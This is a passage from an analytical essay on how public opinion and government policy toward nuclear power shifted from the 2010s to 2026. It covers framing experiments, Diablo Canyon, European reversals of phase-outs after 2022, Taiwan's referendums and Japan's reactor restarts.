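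A larger American experiment did find one. In August 2010, 1,600 people rated their support for nuclear energy from 1 to 7 for *The Politicization of Science and Support for Scientific Innovations* (Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, 2013). Those who read no message beforehand, the control group, averaged 4.46. Support was somewhat higher among people who first read that nuclear energy releases less pollution and greenhouse gas than coal and oil. The biggest gain over the control group, more than 10 percent or roughly half a point, came when the message also described science as objective and cited a scientific consensus that deep burial can isolate nuclear waste.

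The gain disappeared when another version added a warning that politicians and others pick the science that suits their agendas. The environmental message then no longer raised support, even among people who generally trusted science, and support across the whole sample fell below the control group's. People with little trust in science became more favorable only when they read the praise of science, the environmental message and the evidence on waste together. In a separate study, Bolsen and colleagues found that a message about radiation's health effects lowered support with or without the same warning. Such warnings seem to weaken the case for nuclear power more than the case against it.

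Longer discussion can also change people's minds. In September 2021, 962 Americans read a briefing on climate and energy and debated it online in small groups. *Deliberative Approach to Energy and Climate Challenges* (Ono, 2021), written for one of the event's partner organizations, reports that Californians' support for new-generation nuclear power rose by 15 points, bringing them closer to the Texans who took part, as Euronews (2021) also noted. Opinion changed little in a control group of 671 people who did not deliberate. But participants answered 72 questions on many subjects, so it isn't clear how much of the shift came from the climate argument. According to Stanford CDDRL, first-time voters at a later event also strongly supported new-generation nuclear energy after deliberating, but they became more opposed to banning new gasoline cars.

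Bisconti (2022), in *New Nuclear Power Plants in the Climate Change Discourse*, reports that 51 percent of people who had opposed nuclear energy switched to favoring it after hearing about advantages such as clean air and reliability. This is the most dramatic figure but also the least reliable, because Bisconti is a pollster with ties to the nuclear industry and the respondents heard a favorable case just before answering again. *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that such experiments probably exaggerate changes in opinion because people ordinarily hear opposing arguments too.

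Many people also don't know that nuclear power is low-carbon, the fact on which the climate argument depends. In a survey reported in Sustainability by Numbers' *Many people don't know that nuclear power is low-carbon*, 81 percent knew that solar and wind were low-carbon, but only 46 percent knew that nuclear was. In an American survey, 27 percent thought nuclear power was a major cause of climate change. *Nuclear Cognition*, a review by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, concludes that most Americans think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks, and that their answers mostly reflect political and cultural identity.

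The climate argument seems to have spread furthest among people who choose to discuss energy. L'Her, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of climate change and accidents on perception differs among energy technologies*, used a language model to classify more than 26 million English-language tweets from 2009 to 2022 as positive or negative. In tweets that mentioned climate, nuclear power was the only energy source to become steadily more popular, and in recent years it overtook wind and solar. In other tweets, sentiment toward it stayed neutral, as it did for gas and hydropower. Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public. About the same share of them viewed nuclear power positively in 2020 as in 2010, so much of the improvement was a recovery from the decline after Fukushima.

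### Scientists, campaigners and a Green party

In November 2013 four climate scientists, James Hansen, Ken Caldeira, Kerry Emanuel and Tom Wigley, published an open letter to environmentalists who opposed nuclear power. They argued that wind and solar could not grow fast enough to provide cheap, reliable power on the scale the world needed, and that every credible path to a stable climate included a substantial role for nuclear power. They asked environmental groups to support safer reactors, but more than 300 groups signed a reply rejecting the idea. Solar power has since grown much faster and become much cheaper than most forecasters expected in 2013. This weakens the scientists' argument about speed but leaves open how to supply electricity on still winter nights.

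*An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015) argued more broadly that people spare nature by concentrating their activities in dense cities, intensive farms and compact power plants. It called nuclear fission the only zero-carbon technology proven able to meet most of a modern economy's energy needs. Its 18 authors included Stewart Brand, a veteran of the 1960s counterculture, and Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, the founders of the Breakthrough Institute. Many environmentalists wanted rich societies to consume less and objected to the manifesto's promise that this would be unnecessary. But it gave pro-nuclear environmentalists a common philosophy, and small ecomodernist groups formed in several countries.

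Some of the new campaigners came from inside the industry. Heather Matteson and Kristin Zaitz, who worked at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, founded Mothers for Nuclear in 2016 to argue for nuclear power as parents worried about their children's future. Their audience was skeptical. In a 2021 survey by the Good Energy Collective and the polling group Data for Progress, only 27 percent of women viewed advanced nuclear energy favorably, compared with 56 percent of men. The founders knew the plant well, but their jobs depended on it, so critics could easily dismiss them.

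Zion Lights, a former spokesperson for the British protest movement Extinction Rebellion, had no such stake. She changed her mind about nuclear power after a friend corrected her account of Fukushima. Reuters Events' *Grassroots advocates work to change the narrative around nuclear* describes how in 2020 she staged a picnic and a swim beside the Sizewell nuclear plant in England to show that it was safe. The plant's operators, more nervous about public attention than she was, phoned and asked her to stop.

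RePlanet, a European network that later renamed itself WePlanet, pressured environmental organizations directly. In 2023 Ia Aanstoot, an 18-year-old Swedish climate activist working with the network, publicly urged Greenpeace to drop its legal challenge to the European Union's decision to label some nuclear investments as green. Greenpeace did not change its position.

The climate activist Greta Thunberg gave nuclear power more limited support. In October 2022 she told German television that it would be a mistake to close reactors that were already running in order to focus on coal, but she did not endorse building new ones. Within a week, Germany's chancellor granted the country's last three reactors a short extension, but the government had already been planning one.

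Among political parties, the Finnish Greens changed their position most clearly. They had left governing coalitions in 2002 and 2014 over decisions to allow new reactors. In May 2022 their party congress adopted a program that described nuclear power as sustainable energy and supported longer lives for existing reactors. It also called for easier licensing of small modular reactors, which generate up to roughly 300 megawatts and are designed to be built largely in factories. Members of the party's science and technology group had argued for the change for years.

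It was unusually easy for Greens to change their position in Finland. The government had kept approving reactors despite the party's opposition, and the country was building a permanent underground repository for spent fuel, which removed a standard objection. The new program mainly made the Greens less likely to bring down a coalition that approved a reactor, and did not itself lead to one being built. The German Greens, whose movement grew out of the fight against nuclear power, did not make the same change.

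### The environmentalists who remain opposed

Most large environmental organizations continued to oppose nuclear power. In 2020 more than 100 American groups objected to bills supporting it. According to the Good Energy Collective, the groups considered nuclear power dirty, dangerous, expensive and "too slow to address climate change".

Cost and slow construction are strong arguments against new reactors in rich democracies. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original price. Wind and solar farms usually start displacing coal much sooner. Supporters of nuclear power reply that the price per megawatt-hour of wind and solar power leaves out the cost of covering hours without wind or sun. That cost is small when renewables supply a fifth of a grid's electricity and much larger when they supply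 nearly all of it. Supporters also point to France, which replaced most of its fossil-fuel generation with reactors in about fifteen years, though that was in the 1970s and 1980s, when construction was faster.

Neither objection applies much to a reactor that is already running, so an environmentalist can oppose new plants and still want to keep old ones without contradiction. Thunberg holds roughly this position.

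The dispute over nuclear waste is partly about consent. Spent fuel sits at 76 sites in 34 American states because the federal government has never opened a permanent repository. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, partly because the state had little political power, and the government stopped funding the project in 2010 after decades of opposition. Uranium mining left more than 500 abandoned mines in the Navajo Nation alone. The Good Energy Collective regards waste storage as a political problem rather than a technical one. It accepts the communities' complaints and wants the industry to clean up old mines and build only where residents agree. This is a better reply to people who never agreed to host the waste than citing nuclear power's low death rate per terawatt-hour, which does not address their objection.

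Opponents also argue that nuclear power crowds out renewables by taking money and space on the grid. In *Nature Energy*, Sovacool, Schmid and colleagues (2020) compared 123 countries over 25 years and found that those with more renewable electricity tended to have lower carbon emissions, while those with more nuclear power did not. They also found that the two sources tended to displace each other. Fell, Gilbert and colleagues (2022) reexamined the question in the same journal and found that both sources were associated with lower emissions. Comparisons between countries are a poor guide because rich countries built most of the reactors and also emit more for other reasons. Reactor closures are better evidence, and in Germany and most of the American cases fossil fuels replaced much of the lost output.

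### Diablo Canyon

Both camps of environmentalists fought over Diablo Canyon, a plant with two reactors on the central California coast. The dispute began before the plant was built, when the Sierra Club's board accepted the site in the 1960s to protect nearby sand dunes. David Brower, the club's executive director, opposed the decision, and he founded Friends of the Earth after leaving the club in 1969.

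In June 2016 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), agreed with Friends of the Earth, the Natural Resources Defense Council, labor unions and other groups to stop seeking new federal licenses and close the reactors when the existing licenses expired in 2024 and 2025. The parties proposed to replace the output with energy efficiency, renewables and storage. PG&E expected to need less constant generation as solar power grew and as customers left for local public suppliers. Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor, sat on the state commission that extended the plant's coastal lease that month, but only until 2025. State regulators approved the closure in January 2018.

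Mothers for Nuclear and Shellenberger campaigned against the plan from the start but failed to persuade the state. The campaign grew in late 2021, when researchers at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that running the plant until 2035 would cut California's power-sector emissions by more than 10 percent a year and save $2.6 billion. Isabelle Boemeke, a Brazilian model whom the media-analysis company Commetric calls the first nuclear energy influencer, promoted the cause online. In February 2022, dozens of scientists, including the former energy secretary Steven Chu, asked Newsom, by then governor, to keep the reactors open.

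Meanwhile California had run short of electricity. During a heat wave in August 2020 the grid operator ordered the state's first rolling blackouts in almost two decades. The shortage came in the evening, when solar output falls but air conditioners are still running. Drought then reduced hydropower, and supply problems delayed new solar farms and batteries. In April 2022 Newsom said he would consider keeping Diablo Canyon open with help from a new $6 billion federal fund for struggling reactors. In September he signed SB 846, which allowed the reactors to run until 2029 and 2030 and gave PG&E a state loan of up to $1.4 billion. Within days another heat wave pushed demand to a record.

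The timing suggests that grid reliability decided the matter. Campaigners had made the climate argument without success in 2016, and the plant's carbon emissions had not changed since, but the fear of blackouts was new. Lawmakers also added only about five years to the plant's life, enough time to build replacements, which makes little sense if they had come to see nuclear power as a lasting answer to climate change. Like the students in the first British experiment, the state used nuclear power to fill a gap.

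Advocacy probably still helped. By 2022 the campaigners had a costed proposal and the support of well-known scientists, so Newsom could reverse a deal with major environmental groups and still claim to be acting for the climate. The size of this effect is hard to judge because California had no comparable nuclear plant without a campaign to save it. Friends of the Earth sued PG&E in 2023 to enforce the 2016 agreement, and lost.

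Diablo Canyon supplied about 10 percent of California's electricity in 2024, and its extension lets the state rely less on fossil fuels while it builds more renewables, according to the Governor of California (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) lists federal credits for the plant covering January 2023 to December 2026. In Nuclear News' *Diablo Canyon receives partial Civil Nuclear Credit payment*, Ted Garrish, the department's assistant secretary for nuclear energy, justifies a payment by citing California's growing demand for "affordable, reliable, and secure electricity" and doesn't mention carbon.

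State officials issued the last permits in February 2026, and on April 2 federal regulators renewed both reactors' licenses for 20 years. These were the 99th and 100th reactor license renewals, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues 100th Renewed License with Diablo Canyon Approvals* (2026). Federal law now allows the reactors to run until 2044 and 2045. But Nuclear News' *NRC approves Diablo Canyon license renewal, extension* (2026) notes that under the 2022 law, California's legislature would have to vote again to keep them open past 2030.

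## The energy shock of 2022 and the reversal of phase-outs

California kept Diablo Canyon open because it was short of electricity on hot evenings. Europe faced a much larger shortage in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24 and, over the following months, cut off most of the gas it sold to the European Union. The EU had bought about two-fifths of its imported gas from Russia, and Germany had bought more than half.

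The loss of gas reversed the economics that had closed American reactors a decade earlier. In European wholesale markets, as in American ones, gas plants often set the price of electricity. A typical gas plant uses about two megawatt-hours of gas to make one megawatt-hour of electricity. In early 2021, when gas cost about €20 per megawatt-hour, the fuel for that electricity cost about €40. In late August 2022 gas passed €300, which put the fuel cost above €600. The average wholesale price of electricity in Germany rose from about €30 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to about €235 in 2022, while a reactor's running costs hardly changed.

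Reactors could only partly make up for the gas shortage. Most European gas heats buildings or supplies factories, and reactors can replace only the gas burned to make electricity. Several eastern members of the European Union also bought their reactor fuel from Russia. In France, corroded pipes and low, warm rivers took about half of the reactors out of service for part of 2022, and the country became a net importer of electricity for the first time in 42 years.

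The war also brought new nuclear dangers. Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site on the first day of the invasion, and a week later they seized Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, after a battle that set a building on fire. If dread had been the main influence on opinion, support for nuclear power should have fallen.

### Surveys before and after the invasion

Support for nuclear power instead rose between 2021 and 2022. *A return to grace for nuclear power in European public opinion* (Brugidou and Bouillet, 2023) compared answers from both years of an international survey on climate change and found increases of 18 points in Italy, 15 in Germany, 14 in Britain, 13 in Spain and 12 in Belgium. Both researchers work for EDF, the state utility that runs France's reactors, but their analysis includes much that is awkward for a nuclear company.

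Support for fossil fuels rose as well. Compared with 2021, average support was 28 percent higher for nuclear power, 18 percent higher for gas plants and 39 percent higher for coal plants. Coal's lead means little, because proportional increases look larger for sources that start with little support. But greater trust in nuclear power itself would not explain why support for coal rose too. People seem to have wanted more of any energy source that might prevent power cuts and hold down bills. The cost of living had replaced the pandemic as the main public concern in these countries.

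Even as energy prices made people more willing to accept nuclear power, 60 to 70 percent of people in France, Germany and Britain still thought an underground waste repository would be dangerous for those living nearby. British researchers found similar reluctant acceptance in the 2000s, when the reason was climate change.

Századvég, a Hungarian foundation, ran a larger survey for Hungary's government, which had hired Russia's state nuclear company to build two reactors. Its interviewers telephoned 38,000 adults across Europe between October 13 and December 7, 2022, and asked how much of their country's energy should come from nuclear plants. In the European Union, the share answering "much" or "very much" had risen from 26 to 40 percent in a year, and the share answering "none" had fallen from 26 to 15 percent.

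A later round, with fieldwork from November 2025 to January 2026, gives 37 percent in favor and 15 percent opposed. This looks like almost no change since 2022, but Századvég left people without an opinion out of the later figures and had kept them in the earlier ones. Removing them from every round gives a different picture:

| Survey | Much or very much | A little or not very much | None |
|---|---|---|---|
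| 2016 | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| August–September 2021 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| October–December 2022 | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 37% | 48% | 15% |

About half of the jump in strong support had disappeared by early 2026, after energy prices fell, but opposition had not recovered. The shock seems to have produced some temporary enthusiasm and a longer-lasting drop in opposition.

The table also shows a large shift before the war, though this is less certain because the 2016 figures come from a different project, the European Social Survey. French evidence also suggests that the shift began before the war. In a separate survey that Brugidou and Bouillet analyzed, 53 percent of French people favored a future for nuclear power in June 2022, 15 points more than a year before. They trace the start of the rise to the election campaigns of 2021 and 2022, when candidates on the right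 attacked wind farms. President Emmanuel Macron announced six new reactors two weeks before the invasion.

None of these surveys isolates the effect of the war. To do that, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after the invasion, or compare people they happened to interview just before it with people they interviewed just after. The best argument for an effect is that support jumped within a year among both left-wing and right-wing voters in countries with very different politics, which an election campaign in one country cannot explain.

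High prices may have been the part of the shock that mattered most to public support. Biten Butorac, Nicoli and Lalli (2026), in *Unpacking public support for nuclear energy*, asked people in six European countries in May 2025 to judge imaginary nuclear projects whose features varied at random. Low electricity prices raised support the most, followed by lower carbon dioxide emissions. Projects that used domestic or EU fuel also did better, which suggests that energy independence had some appeal too. The ranking depends partly on the range of prices and emissions the researchers offered, but it is consistent with a survey of 2,010 people in Germany and France. In that survey, reported in *Public perceptions of energy security risks and energy transition support*, Sloot, Limbach and colleagues (2026) found that affordability was the leading energy concern in both countries, ahead of dependence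 on imports and environmental damage.

### Belgium changes its law but not its closures

A 2003 Belgian law required all seven of the country's reactors to close and banned new ones. In March 2022, three weeks after the invasion, a government that included Green parties decided to keep the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running for ten years beyond their 2025 closing date.

The reactors belonged to Electrabel, a subsidiary of the French company Engie, which had been preparing to leave the nuclear business. It agreed to the extension only after the state took a half share in the two reactors and accepted responsibility for the company's nuclear waste in return for €15 billion. Both reactors returned to service in 2025 after long inspections.

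World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) dates the other five closures to September 2022 (Doel 3), January 2023 (Tihange 2) and 2025 (Doel 1, Tihange 1 and Doel 2). Belgium shut the first two, both working reactors, during the gas crisis. In May 2025 a new parliament repealed the phase-out by a large majority, but two more reactors closed within the following seven months. The repeal allowed owners to keep operating their reactors, but Engie did not want to.

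In April 2026 the Belgian government began talks with Engie to buy all seven reactors and take on their staff and dismantling costs. The two sides missed target dates of October 1 and November 4 because they disagreed over the price, and moved the target to December 12. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws to force a sale if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

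### Why Germany closed its last reactors

When Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany had three reactors left: Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2. They produced about 6 percent of the country's electricity and had to close by the end of 2022 under the law passed after the Fukushima accident.

Polls differ on how far German opinion had moved. In a *Der Spiegel* poll from August 2022, reported in Semafor's *The Ukraine war is causing a vibe shift on nuclear energy* (2023), only 22 percent wanted to shut the plants and 41 percent wanted to build new ones, up from 3 percent in a similar poll three decades earlier. But *The Impact of Russia's Invasion of Ukraine on Germany's Energy Choice Attitudes* (2024) describes a survey from August 28, 2022, two days after gas prices peaked, in which 42 percent agreed with closing the plants on schedule and 32 percent disagreed. The paper nevertheless concludes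 that many Germans opposed the closure and that its result was similar to a poll in which 80 percent supported keeping the reactors running.

The study's own figures show the opposite, but its sample represents the country poorly. Its 600 complete answers came from an online questionnaire in English, run on a single day with no quotas for age or region, and the average respondent was 37. The national polls are more credible, and they kept showing the same result. In April 2023, as the reactors closed, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought the exit was wrong and 34 percent thought it was right.

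The government had rejected an extension on March 8, 2022, for practical reasons:

- **Fuel.** The owners had bought only enough to last until the end of the year. New fuel elements would take at least a year to arrive. Stretching the old fuel into the winter would have meant running the reactors at lower power in the summer, with little extra electricity overall.
- **Licenses.** The reactors' right to produce electricity expired on December 31 by law. They had also last undergone a full safety review in 2009. The next one had been due in 2019, but the law excused plants that were about to close.
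- **Staff.** The owners had planned retirements and transfers around the closing date, and control-room operators take years to train.
- **Ownership.** The utilities had already adapted their businesses to the exit and wanted the state to carry the risks of any extension.

These obstacles were real, but the phase-out itself had created most of them, since operators don't order fuel for reactors that are about to close. Parliament could have changed the licenses, and fuel ordered in March 2022 could have arrived in time for the winter of 2023. An extension would have required a firm decision in the first weeks of the war, a gap in operation and probably public money.

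Germany's governing coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and the pro-business Free Democrats disagreed about how long to run the country's three remaining reactors. The Free Democrats wanted to buy new fuel and run them for longer, and the Greens refused. On September 5, 2022, Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister, proposed to close Emsland on time and hold the other two in reserve until April, but the Free Democrats objected. On October 17 Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, overruled both parties and ordered all three reactors to run until April 15, 2023. The resulting law kept Emsland open for the Free Democrats, but it gave the Greens a final closing date and limited the reactors to the fuel they already had.

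Majority support for an extension in the polls had little influence on this bargain. For many Green members, ending nuclear power was a reason to belong to the party, while most Germans who favored an extension probably cared more about other issues. Party leaders therefore had to give the members' views more weight than a poll would. The pressure then disappeared because the winter was mild, new terminals began to import liquefied gas by ship, and wholesale prices fell well before April.

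Belgium, like Germany, had Greens in government, including its energy minister. Doel 3 and Tihange 2, which were due to close within a year of the invasion, closed on schedule, and the German reactors closed within a few months of their scheduled date. Only the Belgian reactors with three years left got a substantial extension. Time to prepare therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as ideology. If Germany's law had set the closing date at 2025, the argument within its coalition might well have ended differently.

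The exit has since become harder to undo each year as the owners dismantle the plants. The Christian Democrats, who returned to power in 2025, had campaigned on examining whether the last reactors could restart, but their coalition agreement with the Social Democrats did not include a return to nuclear power. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake. A majority of Germans also regretted the decision by then, but the country had no reactor that it could restart.

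### Sweden, Italy and the World Bank

Sweden uses hardly any gas for electricity, but it shares a market with countries that do, and prices in its south soared in 2022. Swedes had voted in a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear power, and parliament had already ended that policy in 2010 by allowing new reactors to replace old ones. The country still had a target of 100 percent renewable electricity by 2040. In June 2023 parliament changed "renewable" to "fossil-free", which allowed nuclear power to count toward the target. The following year Sweden also removed its limit of ten reactors and the rule that confined them to existing sites.

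The war sped up a change that Swedish politicians had already begun. The center-right Moderates and Christian Democrats had left a cross-party energy agreement in 2019 over nuclear power, and they won office in 2022 promising new reactors. Private companies were slow to build them, so the state offered cheap loans and guaranteed prices. In June 2026 it decided to take a 60 percent stake in Videberg Kraft, a company that plans three reactors near the existing Ringhals plant (World Nuclear News, *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft*, 2026). After the next election, the four parties forming the new government agreed in late November to maintain the focus on nuclear power (Cunnane, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*, 2026).

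Italy has gone less far. Its voters had rejected nuclear power in 1987 and 2011, and it had no working reactors to save. Giorgia Meloni's government drafted a law to allow new ones, citing climate targets, growing demand and the dependence on imported energy that the war had exposed. The lower house passed it on June 4, 2026, by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate on September 23 by 81 to 51.

Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that Italy's new nuclear law sets out principles and gives the government 12 months to write the rules on licensing, safety, sites and waste. The law does not itself permit anyone to build a reactor. The minister responsible hopes for a first plant in 2033 or 2034. Italy still has no national repository for the waste from its old reactors, because the communities at the sites experts judged suitable all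 refuse to take it.

Cost may be a greater obstacle than public opinion. A June 2026 poll found about 55 percent of Italians in favor of next-generation plants, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl. But industry estimates in ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) range from €3 billion to €6 billion for a single 300-megawatt reactor. That is €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt, several times what American planners expected to pay for a large plant around 2010, even after inflation. Michele Governatori of ECCO, an Italian climate think tank, expects the new rules mainly to show how few private investors are interested.

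In June 2025, long after gas prices had fallen, the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, told staff that the board had agreed to lift its ban on funding nuclear power. The bank had financed only one nuclear plant, in Italy in 1959, and had formally ruled out funding any more in 2013. It would begin by helping countries extend the lives of existing reactors and improve their grids, and would work to speed up the development of small modular reactors. Electricity demand in developing countries, where the bank lends, was on course to more than double by 2035, and the United States, the bank's largest shareholder, had pressed for the change. Germany had long objected to nuclear lending, but its new government was less hostile.

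### Taiwan's referendums

Taiwanese voters have decided questions about nuclear power by referendum several times. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986 and made a "nuclear-free homeland" a core goal, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From "Nuclear-Free Homeland" to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). Its main rival, the Kuomintang (KMT), built all three of the island's nuclear plants. In 2018 voters repealed a legal deadline to close the reactors by 2025, but the DPP government kept to its plan to close them by then. In 2021 voters narrowly rejected resuming construction of a fourth plant.

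Taiwan's last reactor, the second unit at the Maanshan plant, shut down in May 2025 when its 40-year license expired. That month the legislature, where the opposition had a majority, changed the law to let reactors run longer. In a referendum on August 23, about 74 percent of voters supported restarting Maanshan, but the proposal failed because it received only 4.3 million yes votes and needed about 5 million, a quarter of the electorate.

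The government changed course anyway. The state utility, Taipower, submitted a restart plan in 2026, and the nuclear regulator had finished reviewing it by late September, World Nuclear News reported in *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). The KMT demanded that President William Lai apologize for the phase-out, according to the Taipei Times article *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026).

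On November 28, 2026, a second referendum passed. Preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) show about 62 percent in favor of using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy" and abolishing the nuclear-free policy. The drop from 74 percent in 2025 does not mean that support had fallen, because opponents could defeat the earlier proposal by staying home, and turnout was under 30 percent. The 2026 vote coincided with local elections, which bring out many more people. However, its wording favored a yes, since few voters object to reviving the economy.

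### The Hormuz crisis of 2026

By the time of the second referendum, Taiwan was in another energy shock. War between the United States and Iran broke out around the end of February 2026 and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the strait before the war, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Hormuz and the Energy Transition*. Much of the world's liquefied gas had also passed through it, including about a third of Taiwan's supply. By the end of August, Taipower had paid over $2 billion more for gas than it would have at prewar prices. *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026) reports that business groups urged the government to restart its reactors faster.

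The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich oil-importing countries, expects the energy crisis to "reinforce the comeback of nuclear power". By November the world had lost 60 billion cubic metres of gas from the Gulf, compared with a fall of about 80 billion in Russian pipeline gas to the European Union in 2022. The agency says many countries have responded by confirming or strengthening nuclear plans or extending the lives of reactors, and some are reconsidering legal restrictions. *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (World Nuclear News, 2026) summarizes the agency's annual outlook, which contains these findings.

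So far the crisis has mostly sped up decisions that governments had already made. Taiwan's legislature had made longer licenses possible again nine months before the war, Belgium's government had said in February 2025 that it wanted longer extensions, and Italy's bill was already before parliament. The IEA also raised its forecast for nuclear generation, but much of the increase is in China, which was building reactors quickly before the war, and the United States, which exports gas.

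The effect on public opinion is harder to judge. Századvég finished its latest interviews in January 2026, a few weeks before the war, so repeating them would show whether strong support jumps again when gas becomes expensive. Support for coal may also rise, as it did in the European surveys of 2022. *Iran war energy shock boosts solar and nuclear power* (Delgado and Arasu, 2026) reports the IEA's view that coal could remain a fallback in energy crises. Countries that still have coal plants can burn more coal within weeks, whereas a new reactor ordered during the Hormuz crisis would not supply electricity until the 2030s.

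## Japan's reactor restarts, 2011 to 2026

Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima but dismantled only some of them, so many could still return to service. In an energy crisis, restarting these was a quicker option than ordering new ones. The first restart under new safety rules took about two years of reviews and negotiations, and the most disputed one took more than twelve.

Before the accident, 54 reactors supplied about 30 percent of Japan's electricity. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after March 2011 national and local leaders would not let them start again, though no law ordered a shutdown. The last one went offline in May 2012. Two reactors at the Oi plant then ran for a little over a year under provisional safety standards, and after September 2013 Japan had no nuclear electricity for almost two years.

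By April 2026, 15 of the 33 reactors that Japan still considered operable had restarted, according to National Herald's *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster*.

| Return to commercial operation | Reactors |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Sendai 1 and 2 |
| 2016 | Takahama 3, Ikata 3 |
| 2017 | Takahama 4 |
| 2018 | Oi 3 and 4, Genkai 3 and 4 |
| 2021 | Mihama 3 |
| 2023 | Takahama 1 and 2 |
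| 2024 | Onagawa 2 |
| 2025 | Shimane 2 |
| 2026 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 |

Ten of the 15 reactors restarted before 2022, when polls still showed more Japanese people opposing restarts than supporting them. A change in national opinion therefore can't explain most of the restarts. The decisions depended on a regulator, a few local politicians and sometimes a judge.

### What a restart requires

Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced it, and in July 2013 the NRA's stricter standards took effect. Every utility had to apply for a new review, in which it had to estimate the strongest earthquake and highest tsunami that could strike the site and show that the plant would withstand them and could cool the core if all normal power failed. The NRA approves the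 basic design first, then the detailed construction plans and operating rules, and then inspects the finished work.

The utility meanwhile builds sea walls, backup power supplies and other defenses. It also has to build a separate anti-terrorism facility that could prevent the reactor's containment from failing after a deliberate aircraft crash. Operators there can lower the pressure in the reactor, inject water and release gas through a filter. The NRA first set a deadline of July 2018 for this facility at every plant, five years after the new standards took effect. In 2016 it changed the deadline to five years after it approved the construction plans for the main plant. In 2019 it decided to stop any reactor that missed the deadline, and in March 2020 Sendai 1 became the first to shut down for this reason.

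Local consent comes next, although no law requires it. Utilities have safety agreements with the town and prefecture that host each plant, and by custom they wait for both to agree before restarting a reactor. The national government has also promised to seek local understanding, so overriding a governor would be politically damaging. A host town gets tax revenue, subsidies and jobs from its plant. Other towns within 30 kilometers must prepare evacuation plans but usually receive much less of the money and have no say in the decision. The custom therefore gives a veto to the host town, which has the most to gain from a restart, and to the governor, who answers to voters across the prefecture.

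Courts can still stop a reactor that has passed every other step. In March 2016 a district court in Shiga, which borders Takahama's prefecture, barred Takahama 3 and 4 from operating. Unit 3 was running and had to shut down the next day. A higher court lifted the order a year later. Judges in Hiroshima twice stopped Ikata 3, once because of a volcano about 130 kilometers away, and other judges later reversed both orders. In 2021 another court barred Tokai 2, northeast of Tokyo, from operating because most of the towns around it had no adequate evacuation plan. More than 900,000 people live within 30 kilometers of the plant.

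Sendai 1, in the southwestern prefecture of Kagoshima, was the first reactor to complete all these steps. Its owner applied in July 2013, and the NRA approved the basic design in September 2014. The host city agreed in October, and the governor and prefectural assembly followed in November. A court refused to block the restart in April 2015, and the reactor started up that August.

Tsuruga 2, on the Sea of Japan coast, failed at the first step. The NRA does not allow reactor buildings above an active fault, one that has moved in roughly the past 130,000 years. S&P Global (2024) reported that a fault known as K runs beneath the reactor, whose owner, Japan Atomic Power, argued that K had formed before that period. In 2020 the NRA discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application, which damaged its case. In November 2024 the NRA formally refused to approve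 Tsuruga 2, its first refusal under the 2013 standards. The company had the burden of showing that the fault was not active, and it could not.

### From reducing dependence to "maximum use"

In September 2012 a government led by the Democratic Party of Japan set a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s. The party lost an election three months later. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which had governed for most of the nuclear program's history, returned to power and dropped the phase-out. But its 2014 energy plan promised to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible, and later plans repeated the pledge. For eight years the government sought to restart existing reactors but did not plan new ones.

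On August 24, 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida said the government would consider building new reactors. A telephone poll a few days later, reported in Asia Economy's *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'*, found that 58 percent of respondents opposed new plants and 34 percent supported them.

In February 2023 the cabinet approved a policy of restarting as many reactors as possible, running them for longer and developing replacements for those due to close. Under a law passed that May, time a reactor spends offline for safety reviews or court orders no longer counts toward its normal limit of 40 years plus one 20-year extension. A reactor that lost ten years this way can operate until 70 years after it opened.

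The energy plan of February 2025 dropped the pledge to reduce dependence on nuclear power, as Dragoman's *Is the "Maximum Use" of Nuclear Power Rational?* points out. The government instead intended to make "maximum use" of nuclear power and raise its share of electricity from 8.5 percent in 2023 to about 20 percent in fiscal 2040.

Most other parties had moved as well. In the election of December 2012, many wanted to end nuclear power, some immediately. According to Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026), the Communists, the Social Democrats and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, still opposed it before the election of February 2026. The main opposition group, the Centrist Reform Alliance, wanted Japan to eventually stop using nuclear power but accepted restarts that had local consent. One of the two parties that formed it had previously wanted to end nuclear power as soon as possible.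 Jiji attributes the broader shift to electricity bills, which rose sharply after the shutdowns and again after the invasion of Ukraine, and to the electricity demand expected from artificial intelligence.

### When opinion crossed over

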